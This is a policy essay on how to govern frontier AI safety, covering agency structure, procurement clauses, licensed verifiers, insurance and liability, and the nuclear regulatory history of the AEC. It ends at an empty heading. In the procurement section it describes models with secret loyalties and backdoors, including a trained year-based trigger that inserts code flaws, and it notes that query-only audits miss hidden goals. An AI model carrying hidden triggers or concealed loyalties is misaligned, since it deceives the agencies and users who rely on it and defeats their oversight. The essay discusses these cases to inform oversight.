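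Devanney argues that the United States, France and Japan all built nuclear plants well while they kept promotion and safety together, and stagnated after separating them. But by his own account, Japan's safety agency sat inside the ministry responsible for energy supply before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, so the accident happened under the arrangement he recommends. He blames the new, independent regulator for keeping serviceable plants closed, but does not count the accident against the old one. He also warns that giving safety too little weight can lead people to reject a technology altogether, a warning that fits what Fukushima did to nuclear power in Japan.

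The French example is also weak because, by Devanney's own dates, France completed the separation in 2006, after it had built nearly all the nuclear capacity it needed to decarbonize. Construction might therefore have slowed under any regulator. Devanney also says that US plants from the late 1960s produced some of the cheapest electricity ever and harmed no member of the public, but even if that is true, the combined agency may not have been the reason.

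The argument from speed is also weaker than it seems for AI testing, because a developer can keep training its next model while a 30-day review delays the release of the current one. Combined authority does not guarantee steady decisions either. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models and soon began discussing wider access.

### The atomic agency's bargain

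Between countries, promotion can win cooperation that nobody has the power to compel. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and in return they accept inspections meant to stop them from diverting material to weapons. A government that wants the help has a reason to let inspectors in, and one that cheats risks losing the help. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953 both to share civilian technology and to limit the spread of weapons. According to the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, his other motives included making nuclear development look legitimate and drawing public attention away from its military side. She adds that the resulting safeguards were the ones states would accept, which were not always the most reliable.

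In *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?*, Law and Ho (2023) look to this double mission for lessons because AI arouses hopes and fears similar to those once raised by nuclear technology. They cite two studies of whether peaceful nuclear help encouraged weapons programs. AI could make that danger worse. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2024) warns that an international body might struggle to spread the benefits of general-purpose AI because the same technology can have military uses. A country that received a copy of a powerful model could keep using it after expelling the inspectors. Remote access would be safer because the supplier could withdraw it, but a government might not give up much in return for access that others could cut off.

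Current proposals for an international AI body differ on whether to copy the bargain. The National University of Singapore's *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* calls for an agency that would both spread AI's benefits and reduce its risks. Bayer (2025) proposes one that would address only the dangers of frontier AI, arguing that countries will agree more easily on a narrow task. Much depends on what the countries with the most advanced AI would want in return for letting inspectors in. Technical help would mean little to them because they already have the technology.

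The US testing center has a domestic version of the IAEA's problem. Testing is voluntary, so the center may have to offer companies something in return for taking part, such as security advice or intelligence about foreign hackers. That is a good reason to let a testing body do some work that helps the industry, but it would be a much weaker reason if Congress made testing compulsory.

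## The case for regulating AI through government purchasing

An agency can refuse to buy an AI model unless the supplier has tested it, even though Congress has not made such testing compulsory. It can also demand documentation, security measures and incident reports. Supporters of this approach think the government can use its purchasing to achieve much of what a regulator would, and do so earlier. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* makes this case for military AI. Purchasing requirements can influence how a company designs a new weapon, whereas a legal review determines whether armed forces may use it.

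### The buyer's own interest

An agency that depends on a model has a selfish reason to want it to be reliable, because the agency's work suffers when the model fails. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes a fault that government buyers should especially want to find. A model has a secret loyalty if someone has trained it to advance a particular actor's interests whenever it gets the chance. Such a model might ignore intelligence that incriminates that actor. A backdoor is narrower, since it makes the model misbehave only under a specific condition. In a 2024 experiment that the foundation cites, researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove the trigger failed and led the models to hide their reasoning.

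The foundation argues that the executive branch has a strong incentive to detect models that favor their developer, as does the military to detect models that favor a foreign power. Most government offices use commercial models, so finding such a bias could also protect ordinary users.

But officials have little reason to check whether a model is loyal to them. AI companies depend on the executive branch for contracts, chip export licenses and antitrust decisions, so they may adjust their models to suit its preferences without being asked. The foundation therefore wants Congress to create an evaluator outside the executive branch.

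### From contract clause to commercial product

Purchasing begins to resemble regulation when many agencies use the same contract clause. Agencies across the federal government can buy through contracts run by the General Services Administration (GSA), so one GSA clause can apply to many agencies' purchases. Without such a clause, the government often accepts what vendors already offer. Federal agencies most often buy AI as ordinary commercial software, on commercial terms, according to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026).

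Once the clause is in a contract, the supplier has to certify that it complies and provide supporting documents. Often the supplier is a reseller, or a software company that builds on someone else's model. In that case, it has to pass the relevant duties down to its subcontractors and collect written assurances from them.

Those assurances may be wrong, so the agency also needs a right to audit. The first draft of GSA's AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have let the government run its own automated tests on a model at any time and keep its methods secret. Companies can't easily prepare for a secret test. But tests that only put questions to a model may miss a secret loyalty. The Foundation for American Innovation describes an experiment in which auditors looked for a goal that researchers had hidden in a model. Auditors with access to the model's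 weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and its training data found it, while a team that could only query the model did not. Under federal purchasing guidance, agencies should avoid demanding weights where practicable.

If an audit finds a problem, the agency can ask for a fix, suspend the model or end the contract. Whether it acts depends partly on how hard the model is to replace. Suppose a flaw will do 30 units of harm to the agency and 200 to everyone else, and switching models would disrupt the agency's work by 50 units. An agency that looks only at its own losses will keep the model, even though the flaw does 230 units of harm in total. An agency's threat to leave is therefore less believable when it depends on the model. Toh and Mullins (2026) argue in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the US military mostly rents its AI, has limited capacity to oversee it and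 in some cases relies so heavily on one vendor that it can hardly switch.

Government purchasing benefits the public most when the supplier also improves the product it sells to everyone else. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) points out that the Pentagon is the federal government's biggest technology buyer and that its contract requirements can become de facto rules well beyond military systems. A company will tend to extend a safeguard to all its customers when that is cheaper than maintaining a separate government version, so purchasing is better at spreading cheap safeguards than expensive ones. For example, when a separate version costs $15 million a year, a company would sell everyone the safer model if the safeguard lost it $5 million in commercial sales, but would maintain two versions if it lost $25 million.

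Whether a condition benefits other customers also depends on its type. A company that tests its underlying model learns something about every product built on it, whereas storing government data separately does nothing for other customers. GSA's first draft would have reserved any customized model that a supplier developed under the contract for the government's exclusive use, so the supplier would have needed written permission to sell those improvements to the public.

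### The "unbiased AI" rules

The main purchasing rules for AI so far concern political bias. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", an order covering the large language models (LLMs, the type of AI behind chatbots) that agencies buy. Their answers to factual questions must be truthful and indicate any uncertainty. The models must also be politically neutral, and developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

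OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), guidance from the White House budget office, turned the order into purchasing rules that December. Agencies must request four things from every vendor:

- the developer's policy on acceptable uses;
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarizes how the developer trained and tested the model;
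- guides for users;
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

An agency that wants more assurance can ask the vendor for the results of its own bias tests, or for details of any changes it made to comply with foreign regulations. Contracts should make these requirements a condition of payment, so that the agency can terminate for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The guidance encourages but does not require agencies to apply the rules to national security systems. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget director decides otherwise.

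These rules show how quickly purchasing can work. Agencies had to update their policies by March 11, 2026, less than eight months after Trump signed the order. But the rules do little to regulate safety. Hickok (2026) criticizes the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. An agency may learn about a model's dangerous abilities from its system card, but the guidance does not require any vendor to test for them.

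### The GSA clause

GSA's first draft, issued on March 6, 2026, included more of the requirements a safety regulator might want. It would have required suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours and to notify the government of a change that weakened a model's safeguards within seven days of noticing it. Suppliers would also have had to make a reasonable effort to give agencies 30 days to evaluate a major new version before retiring the old one.

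The same draft licensed the government to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred a system from refusing a request because of its supplier's policies. Some of a frontier model's protections against misuse depend on such policies. Companies would not have had to retrain their models, but they might have had to remove filters and usage limits, even though the government was also asking them to warn it about weaker safeguards.

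Suppliers objected to much of this. The draft banned foreign AI components, including open-source ones, and made each contractor responsible for every AI provider in its supply chain. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Terms for AI* (2026) warned that burdensome terms could drive companies out of the government market and leave agencies less secure.

In June GSA published a narrower version that dropped both the broad license and the ban on refusals (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). But it was stricter on political bias, requiring contractors to "ensure" neutrality rather than make commercial efforts toward it. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes new protections for suppliers, including written notice and a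 chance to fix a violation before termination. Suppliers also would not have to hand over source code, trade secrets or model weights.

The June draft drew more than 75 comments, many of them about who should be responsible for a model. Contractors pointed out in the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that most of them do not own the models they use. The draft required them to certify within 30 days of winning a contract whether a model had been configured to comply with foreign rules, but developers typically don't give them that information. The contractors asked GSA not to hold them liable when a developer refuses to cooperate. According to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026), the data company Palantir called it irrational to make a platform provider answer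 for models it doesn't control, and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. The chipmaker Nvidia said the rule would shut out publishers of open models, who may never handle government data or deal with the government.

These companies all have money at stake, but they are right about control. The budget office concedes in its guidance that what an agency can learn through a reseller depends on the developer's willingness to help.

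GSA issued the final clause in late September. The table compares the three versions. It draws on the March text, Pullin and colleagues' account of the June draft, and Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) for the final wording.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All contracts for AI capabilities | LLMs that process government data, with exceptions | Contracts in which the government is buying AI |
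| Foreign AI | Banned | Suppliers must favor US-controlled models | Some foreign-control rules, which suppliers need not pass down to fully open models |
| Political bias | Commercial efforts to ensure neutrality | Must ensure neutrality | Reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity; most neutrality wording removed |
| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
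| Supplier's liability for the cost of removing a terminated system | Reasonable costs, no cap | Cap set by the contracting officer | At most 25% of the affected order |

The final clause keeps the seven-day warning about weakened safeguards and the government's right to run its own tests. Contractors must also report material violations of the clause within 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

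GSA made the clause mandatory for new contracts from October 19, and contracting officers can add it to existing ones. It is a "class deviation", a change to GSA's purchasing rules that applies before formal rulemaking. GSA also planned to include it in a November 6 update to its main long-term contracts. GSA has not announced dates for the formal rulemaking, which includes another round of public comment. Until that process ends, GSA can simply rescind the clause.

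Some critics of the earlier drafts were relieved, but the government still reserves the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". In Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries that officials could use this undefined phrase to reject companies whose models give answers the officials dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final wording leaves some room for political pressure, though less than the earlier drafts did.

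Between March and September, suppliers won many of the changes they wanted. Some of these changes removed duties that no reseller could have met. But companies evidently lobby over contract clauses much as they lobby over regulations, so regulating AI through purchasing does not avoid industry influence.

### What contracts can't do

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, calls the current American approach "regulation by contract" and considers it profoundly inadequate. She points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Lawfare, 2026) that a contract binds only the parties who sign it. A developer that dislikes the government's terms can give up the government's business and keep selling to everyone else. Some companies told GSA they might look for government work outside its contracts. A developer that lets anyone download its model may never sign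 a government contract.

The terms are also often secret. When OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal in February 2026, it published only parts of the contract and did not say what type it was. Reports suggested that such deals were "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the government's main purchasing rulebook and contain only the protections that the parties negotiate. Within days, after a public backlash, chief executive Sam Altman announced amendments on social media. Outsiders can't judge whether the agreement's limits would hold without reading the full text.

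Tillipman is also skeptical about enforcement, but she is mainly discussing terms that restrict how the government uses a model. In a traditional federal contract, a supplier that objects to a use usually has to keep working and seek money afterwards. Ending the contract does not undo what has already happened. A government enforcing conditions against a supplier is in a much stronger position because it can change or end the contract on its own. Her points about secrecy and limited reach apply in both cases.

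Buyers can also give up their own conditions. GSA's March draft let an agency and a supplier agree to revise several parts of the clause, including the warning about weakened safeguards. The June draft required a contracting officer's written approval instead. A Pentagon AI strategy from January 2026 created a board with the power to waive oversight steps, including testing. *Governance as a “Blocker”* warns that this power is growing while retirements, buyouts and layoffs reduce the purchasing staff who would have to use it well.

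A buyer may also want fewer safeguards. Tillipman quotes the Pentagon strategy: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy required officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts within 180 days and to use models without supplier policies that might limit lawful military applications. This demand led to the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Commanders have an understandable reason to want a model that won't refuse a lawful order during an operation. But people the government might watch with the same model have different interests and are not parties to the contract. Tillipman would leave questions such as domestic surveillance and lethal targeting to Congress and the courts. Purchasing is better suited to problems that hurt the buyer directly, such as leaked government data or an unreliable model.

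## The case for placing safety judgments outside the executive branch

Separate agencies, a combined agency and tougher contracts would all leave the executive branch to judge whether frontier AI is safe. Some critics think it has too much at stake, as promoter, customer and possible shareholder, to judge fairly, however its departments are arranged. They would rather rely on private verifiers, insurers, courts or state governments.

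Supporters of placing safety judgments outside the executive branch often compare AI with other industries. A commentary in Fortune (2026) points out that Boeing is not the only judge of whether its planes are ready to fly, that drug companies don't have the last word on their clinical trials, and that public companies don't audit their own accounts. These examples are a good argument against letting AI companies judge themselves, but federal agencies approve planes and drugs, so only the accounting example supports giving the job to someone outside government.

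Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, worries more about a government that controls AI too tightly. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argues that a central regulator would give every profession that AI threatens, from law to teaching, a single place to lobby for limits on it. In June 2026 he warned that secret testing methods and oversight by the intelligence agencies could let the government decide who gets to use frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (2026). He had by then joined OpenAI, a company that such controls would hurt.

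### Licensed verifiers

In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argue that governments should license private regulators and make AI companies hire them. The government would set the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and the private regulators would work out how to achieve it. Companies could switch between regulators, so the regulators would compete on cost and efficiency. They are not supposed to compete on leniency, because each must achieve the government's outcomes to keep its license. Hadfield and Clark think that officials lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and that industry-written standards lack democratic approval.

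Their main example for frontier AI concerns biological weapons. The government would set a deadline for every frontier developer to contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses. A panel of experts would decide which companies' tests justify high confidence that a model won't help terrorists make dangerous toxins. The panel would start from that general principle and add more specific requirements as it learned from the companies' work.

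Ball would make the system voluntary. A government commission would license several private bodies, and a developer could apply to one of them for certification. That body would publish safety and security standards and audit the developer every year. In return, if a customer misused the developer's model and caused harm, the developer would be protected from tort claims, which are lawsuits seeking compensation for wrongful harm. The protection would not cover reckless or deceitful developers. It also would not cover a developer's own use of a model, so victims could still sue if a model escaped from internal testing and defrauded them.

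Ball defends this shield by comparing AI to the telephone network. Victims of phone fraud can't sue the phone company, and he thinks no company could pay for all the harm people do with a technology this general. The comparison works for ordinary fraud but less well for rare and dangerous abilities, because a developer can test for those before release and train the model to refuse, while a phone company has no similar control over what callers say. Ball is open to a narrower shield that stops at, for example, $500 million in property damage.

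### Who pays the verifier

A developer that chooses and pays its own verifier has a reason to pick a lenient one. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) compares this to the period before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies issuing securities shopped around among credit-rating agencies for good ratings. Gabriel Weil, a law professor and fellow at the Institute for Law and AI, thinks a liability shield makes the conflict of interest worse, because the developer then does whatever earns the shield instead of looking for the best ways to reduce risk.

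Suppose a verifier has five clients that each pay it $10 million a year. If it refuses to certify a flawed model, it loses that client and its income falls to $40 million. If it certifies the model, it keeps all $50 million unless the government finds out and revokes its license. Refusing is more profitable only if the chance of losing the license is above 20%, or above 50% for a verifier with two clients. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers, so several competing verifiers would have very few clients each. More competition between verifiers would therefore make each more dependent on the companies it judges.

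Hadfield and Clark reply that the rating agencies were protected from liability for their mistakes and had no formal government oversight. In Hadfield and Clark's scheme, the government would check each verifier's results, and rivals would have a motive to expose a verifier that cheated. Under Ball's proposal, all of a verifier's clients would lose their legal protection if the commission revoked its license, so a careful developer should avoid a verifier known for leniency. But the threat may be too drastic to carry out. If one verifier had certified three of the five leading developers, revoking its license would expose all three to lawsuits at once, and a government that wanted the industry to win would hesitate to do that.

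Taking the choice of assessor away from the developer would be simpler. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund that would select and pay the assessors, so that none would lose a customer by reporting bad news. California has taken a smaller step. Its law on verifiers, which the governor signed in September 2026, lets them accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess but forbids any payment that depends on the result, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A company that fails its assessment can still hire a different verifier the following year.

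### Who licenses the verifier

However verifiers are paid, someone has to catch the lenient ones, and both proposals give that job to the government. Weil objects that this brings back the problem verifiers were meant to solve, because a public body that could second-guess their technical judgments and resist pressure from powerful companies could do much of the checking itself. Hadfield and Clark answer that it is easier to supervise five or ten verifiers than a thousand AI companies. That is a good answer for banking or hiring, where many companies use AI. For frontier AI, there might be as many verifiers as developers, and the Institute for Security and Technology suggests that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent at this scale.

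The licensing body may also be part of the government that promotes AI. Ball's federal commission would have members appointed by Congress and the president, along with officials such as the director of NIST or of the White House science office. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would have a Commerce Department official chosen by the commerce secretary license verifiers and write their conflict-of-interest rules, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

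As California's bill went through the legislature, the power to choose verifiers moved closer to the executive. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows the successive drafts. An early version had the attorney general, whom voters elect separately from the governor, choose the verifiers. Later versions created a safety commission, and the final law gives the job to the Government Operations Agency. Legislators also dropped a legal presumption that certified developers had taken reasonable care. Courts may now consider an audit but need not accept its conclusion, and developers are not required to have one. As a result, developers have less to gain from a lenient audit, but they also have less reason to pay for a serious one.

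A government can weaken the system without interfering with anyone's license by setting an outcome that is easy to meet. According to SmarterX, Ball suggested in June 2026 that certified auditors check each developer against its own published safety framework. That would stop the government from choosing an easy standard but would let the developer choose one.

A verifier licensed by several countries would depend less on any one of them. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven private regulators that check facial recognition in different ways, and each country decides which ones to trust. A verifier that overlooked a dangerous model to please Washington might lose its license in Canada or Japan. That risk would help only if the developer needed those markets and officials there could recognize a bad audit. Hadfield and Clark admit that their approach can't make up for a government that is unwilling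 to regulate.

### Insurers

Weil would give the verifier's job to insurance companies. The law would make developers liable for the harm they cause and require them to insure against it. An insurer would set the premium based on a model's safety tests, the computing power used to train it and how widely the developer planned to release it. It could also refuse to continue coverage until the developer fixed a problem. It would reassess the risk when the developer began a major training run or released a model's weights. The insurer would have a reason to price the risk accurately, because it would lose money on claims if the premium were too low and lose the customer if it were too high.

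Liability without compulsory insurance has two weaknesses. First, victims generally have to prove that a developer neglected a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm, as Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) adds that the secrecy of AI development makes it hard to establish who is responsible. Second, a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of doing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is only $100 million. If it also had to carry $20 billion of insurance, a fair premium would add about $200 million. This would triple the developer's financial incentive to remove the risk, though it would still be less than a third of the public's.

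Insurers have improved safety before. Supporters of private verifiers often cite Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark appears on billions of products, as proof that a certifier paid by manufacturers can be honest. Weil replies that fire insurers backed the laboratory when it began in 1894, and that it built its reputation while they paid for its mistakes. He thinks the present arrangement still works because a product's buyers are usually the people it could hurt. Frontier AI, by contrast, can hurt people who never chose to use it.

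An insurer may also value precautions that no single customer would pay for. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) explains that making one house fire-resistant also protects the houses next door, and a company that insures the whole neighborhood gains from all of that protection. An insurer that covered several AI developers would have a similar reason to spread good security practices among them.

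So far, though, some insurers are trying to avoid AI risk. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators to let them limit their liability for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* attributes much of the problem to insurers being unable to see which models their customers run or whether the promised safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no good way to verify customers' security, so they charged for bad practices without doing much to stop them. These examples mostly concern businesses that use AI. A law that required developers to buy insurance could also require them to open their records to insurers. Without that access, insurers might again charge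 for bad practices without doing much to stop them.

Weil concedes that insurance can't cover the worst catastrophes. He cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, far more than private insurers could pay. A loss that large would bankrupt an insurer, so the insurer has no more reason than a paid auditor to worry about it. He suggests making all frontier developers share the cost when one of them causes a disaster, as American nuclear operators must after a reactor accident. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers put up money in advance, earn regular payments and bear the loss if a defined disaster happens. Even these bonds would cover only part of the largest losses.

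Weil also argues that the government would need no AI expertise of its own, because it would only set a minimum amount of coverage and check that insurers were solvent. But choosing a sensible minimum requires judging how much harm a model might do, and a government that wanted its industry to grow could set the figure far too low. The figure would be public, though, so it would be easier to criticize than a lenient audit.

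The state may have to insure the largest risks. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory government program that would charge developers above a certain computing threshold a risk-based fee for each training run. The government would then lose money if AI caused a disaster, giving it a financial reason to care about safety. But it could still keep the fees low to help domestic companies, and taxpayers might not notice this subsidy until a disaster happened.

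### Courts and states

A victim can sue an AI company without a licensed verifier or any official's permission, and the judge does not work for the department that promotes the industry. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a California policy report, argues that liability rises automatically with the risk and leaves the choice of precautions to the companies, which often know best how to reduce the risk cheaply.

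Ball considers courts a poor place to make safety rules for frontier AI. Judges and juries have no special knowledge of it, and the first rules would depend on which cases came first. Most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so they set no precedent. By the estimates he cites, victims receive only about half of the money awarded, compared with 85% under the federal program for vaccine injuries. He also fears that one bad ruling could delay American developers by months while China catches up. That risk is speculative, but he is right that lawsuits are a slow and patchy way to write standards. Lawsuits also usually begin after someone has been hurt, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe. Weil would let courts award punitive damages after near misses, so that a developer would pay for a disaster it had narrowly avoided.

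State governments can act earlier. New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for AI developers, according to Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). California requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, which could help a victim show in court that a company had broken its own rules. Connecticut has authorized a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certification would help a company defend itself in court but not fully shield it. Virginia has only ordered a study of verifiers, for which the General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) sets aside $25,000.

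States can also have an interest in promoting AI, since AI companies bring them jobs and tax revenue. But a developer that sells nationwide has to deal with many states, and one strict state can act when the others won't. The FRONTIER Act would preserve some of the states' independence by letting state attorneys general receive safety reports and seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026).

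Courts and states depend less on an impartial licensing body than verifiers do, but Congress could limit their role by capping damages, shielding developers from lawsuits or preempting state AI laws. A president who wanted any of these changes would need a majority in both chambers, whereas a commerce secretary could weaken a system of licensed verifiers by appointing a lenient official to run it.

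## Did splitting the agency work? Nuclear power in the United States and Japan

From 1954 until early 1975, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress then gave regulation to a separate agency. Japan kept its main nuclear regulator inside the industry ministry until after the Fukushima disaster of 2011. People who favor separation would expect the combined agencies to have neglected or hidden unwelcome evidence, and their successors to have handled it better. People who favor a combined agency would expect the successors to have delayed useful plants without making them much safer. People who want safety judgments made outside the executive branch would expect courts, states and independent scientists to have corrected more mistakes than any reorganization did. The case for government purchasing is hard to test here because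 private utilities bought most of the reactors.

Serious nuclear accidents are too rare for accident counts to show whether splitting the agency worked. The agencies' responses to signs that a reactor was less safe than they had assumed are better evidence.

### An agency with two jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear technology to private companies. It required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from radiation, in addition to its weapons work. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes the hurry to develop nuclear power mostly to fear of falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union, since the country had no immediate need for the electricity. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, kept pressing for faster progress. In 1956 two of its members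 proposed making the AEC build six reactors itself.

Biber's theory predicts that an agency in these conditions will neglect safety. Congress could count reactors, but how safe they were was a matter of judgment. Walker and Wellock, historians at the agency that later took over regulation, find that it was easier for AEC officials to assume that the safety questions would be answered than that the reactors would be built.

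In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build the Fermi reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. It was a fast breeder, a type designed to make more fuel than it uses, and engineers had much less experience with it than with water-cooled reactors. The AEC's outside advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, concluded that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the application was under review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional hearing that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The commissioners granted the permit in August by three votes to one and refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy of the advisers' report.

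The permit was conditional, so the company had to resolve the safety questions before it could run the plant. But a regulator will find it harder to reject a finished reactor than a proposed one. Harold Vance, who voted for the permit, admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily have issued it so early, but said that waiting might delay a very important program. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was harmed.

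Congress responded to the dispute by requiring public hearings on reactor applications and publication of the advisers' reports. The Joint Committee's staff also considered splitting the AEC, but advised against it because a purely regulatory agency would have trouble recruiting qualified people. In 1961 the AEC instead separated regulation from development internally. Its regulatory staff had worked under the general manager, who also ran the development programs. Now they worked under a director of regulation, Harold Price, who reported directly to the commissioners. The commissioners were still responsible for both regulation and development.

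### The study that the AEC didn't publish

Since 1957 the Price-Anderson Act had provided up to $500 million of government coverage for a nuclear accident, on top of the $60 million available from private insurers. The law was due to expire in 1967. In 1964, to help make the case for renewing it, the AEC asked scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory to update a 1957 study of the worst possible accident.

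Some officials hoped that better safety equipment would make the new figures less frightening. But reactors had grown larger, and the Brookhaven team did not think it had enough data to count on the equipment working. One early estimate was 45,000 deaths. The team soon decided to leave out casualties, but it still put the damage at $17 billion (Walker 1992, *Containing the Atom*), about 30 times the available insurance.

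A consulting firm tried to estimate the likelihood of a catastrophic reactor accident, but it had data from only 1,500 reactor-years of operation. That was too little to confidently rule out a rate of one catastrophe every 500 reactor-years, which would mean one every five years on average in a country with 100 reactors. The firm believed the true risk was lower but could not prove it.

The AEC showed drafts of its new report to an industry safety committee, which wanted the detailed results kept from the public. In a two-page letter to the Joint Committee in June 1965, the AEC admitted that the damage could be "substantially more" than the 1957 study had found, but gave no figures. Commissioner John Palfrey, who had argued for publication, later told an opponent of a California reactor that no new report existed. This was true only in the sense that the AEC had drafted the report but never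 finished it.

Clifford Beck, who drafted the letter, was the deputy director of regulation. The internal division of 1961 had given the regulators their own chain of command, but they still worried about the industry's prospects. Walker thinks the episode compromised the integrity of the AEC's regulation, although he also finds that the secrecy kept little from reactor engineers that they needed to know.

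### The emergency-cooling hearings

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because radioactive material in its fuel continues to decay. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to get more water to the fuel before it melts. With small reactors, engineers were confident that the containment building would hold in the radioactivity even after a meltdown. In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that a large reactor's containment building might not hold it in. Public safety now depended heavily on emergency cooling systems that nobody had tested at full scale.

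In late 1970 researchers in Idaho heated a model core nine inches long, let the water escape through a break and then injected emergency coolant. About 90% of the coolant flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The tests did not prove that a real system would fail, because a real core was 144 inches long and a real plant had several cooling loops, while the model had one. But the result was unexpected and cast doubt on the calculations behind existing designs.

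Experiments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory raised a second problem. The fuel sits in thin metal tubes, called cladding, and emergency water can't cool it properly if the tubes swell or shatter. Manufacturers claimed the cladding would survive temperatures up to 2,700°F, but at Oak Ridge it became brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, or 35 minutes at 1,950°F.

The regulators needed more experiments, but the Division of Reactor Development and Technology controlled the money for them. Its head, Milton Shaw, gave priority to the breeder reactor. Annual spending on safety research for ordinary water-cooled reactors fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971, just as utilities were ordering much larger plants. Stephen Hanauer, who led the regulators' investigation of the Idaho tests, learned that eight of the 12 researchers supporting the work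 there were about to lose their jobs. The laboratory had also dismantled the test model to build a better one, and had no money to reassemble it.

Promotion was only one reason for the shortage. The White House budget office held down spending, the Idaho contractor managed the main project badly, and Shaw's strict quality standards slowed it further. A separate safety agency might also have been short of money, but its regulators would not have had to compete with the breeder reactor for funds inside their own agency.

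The AEC tried to keep the Idaho results quiet, at first even from the Joint Committee. The *Washington Post* put them on its front page in May 1971. The following month, before Hanauer's group had finished its report, the AEC issued interim rules that required emergency systems to keep the cladding below 2,300°F. The AEC wanted to avoid delaying the more than 50 plant applications it had under review.

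Critics attacked the interim rules, and the AEC agreed to hold hearings. These ran from January 1972 to July 1973, taking up 135 days and producing more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The main dispute was whether computer models based on limited experiments could show that enough water would reach the fuel in time. The AEC defended its rules, but some of its own experts doubted them. Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, two members of the regulatory staff, had warned that nobody understood the cooling systems well enough to base licenses on them. Researchers from the AEC's laboratories also testified that they had doubts.

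The final rule of December 1973 lowered the temperature limit to 2,200°F and made other changes, which Walker and Wellock call small but important. A joint agency had tightened its own safety rule, but only after a newspaper had exposed the problem and outsiders had been able to question the agency's experts in public.

A federal court forced a larger change in July 1971, when it ruled that the AEC had made a "mockery" of a new law on environmental reviews. The incoming chairman, James Schlesinger, declined to appeal and told the industry not to expect the AEC to fight its political battles. When Minnesota tried to limit a plant's radioactive releases to about 3% of what the AEC allowed, the courts held that only the federal government could set such limits. But by then the AEC had proposed cutting its own limits about a hundredfold, partly to answer its critics.

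### The split of 1974

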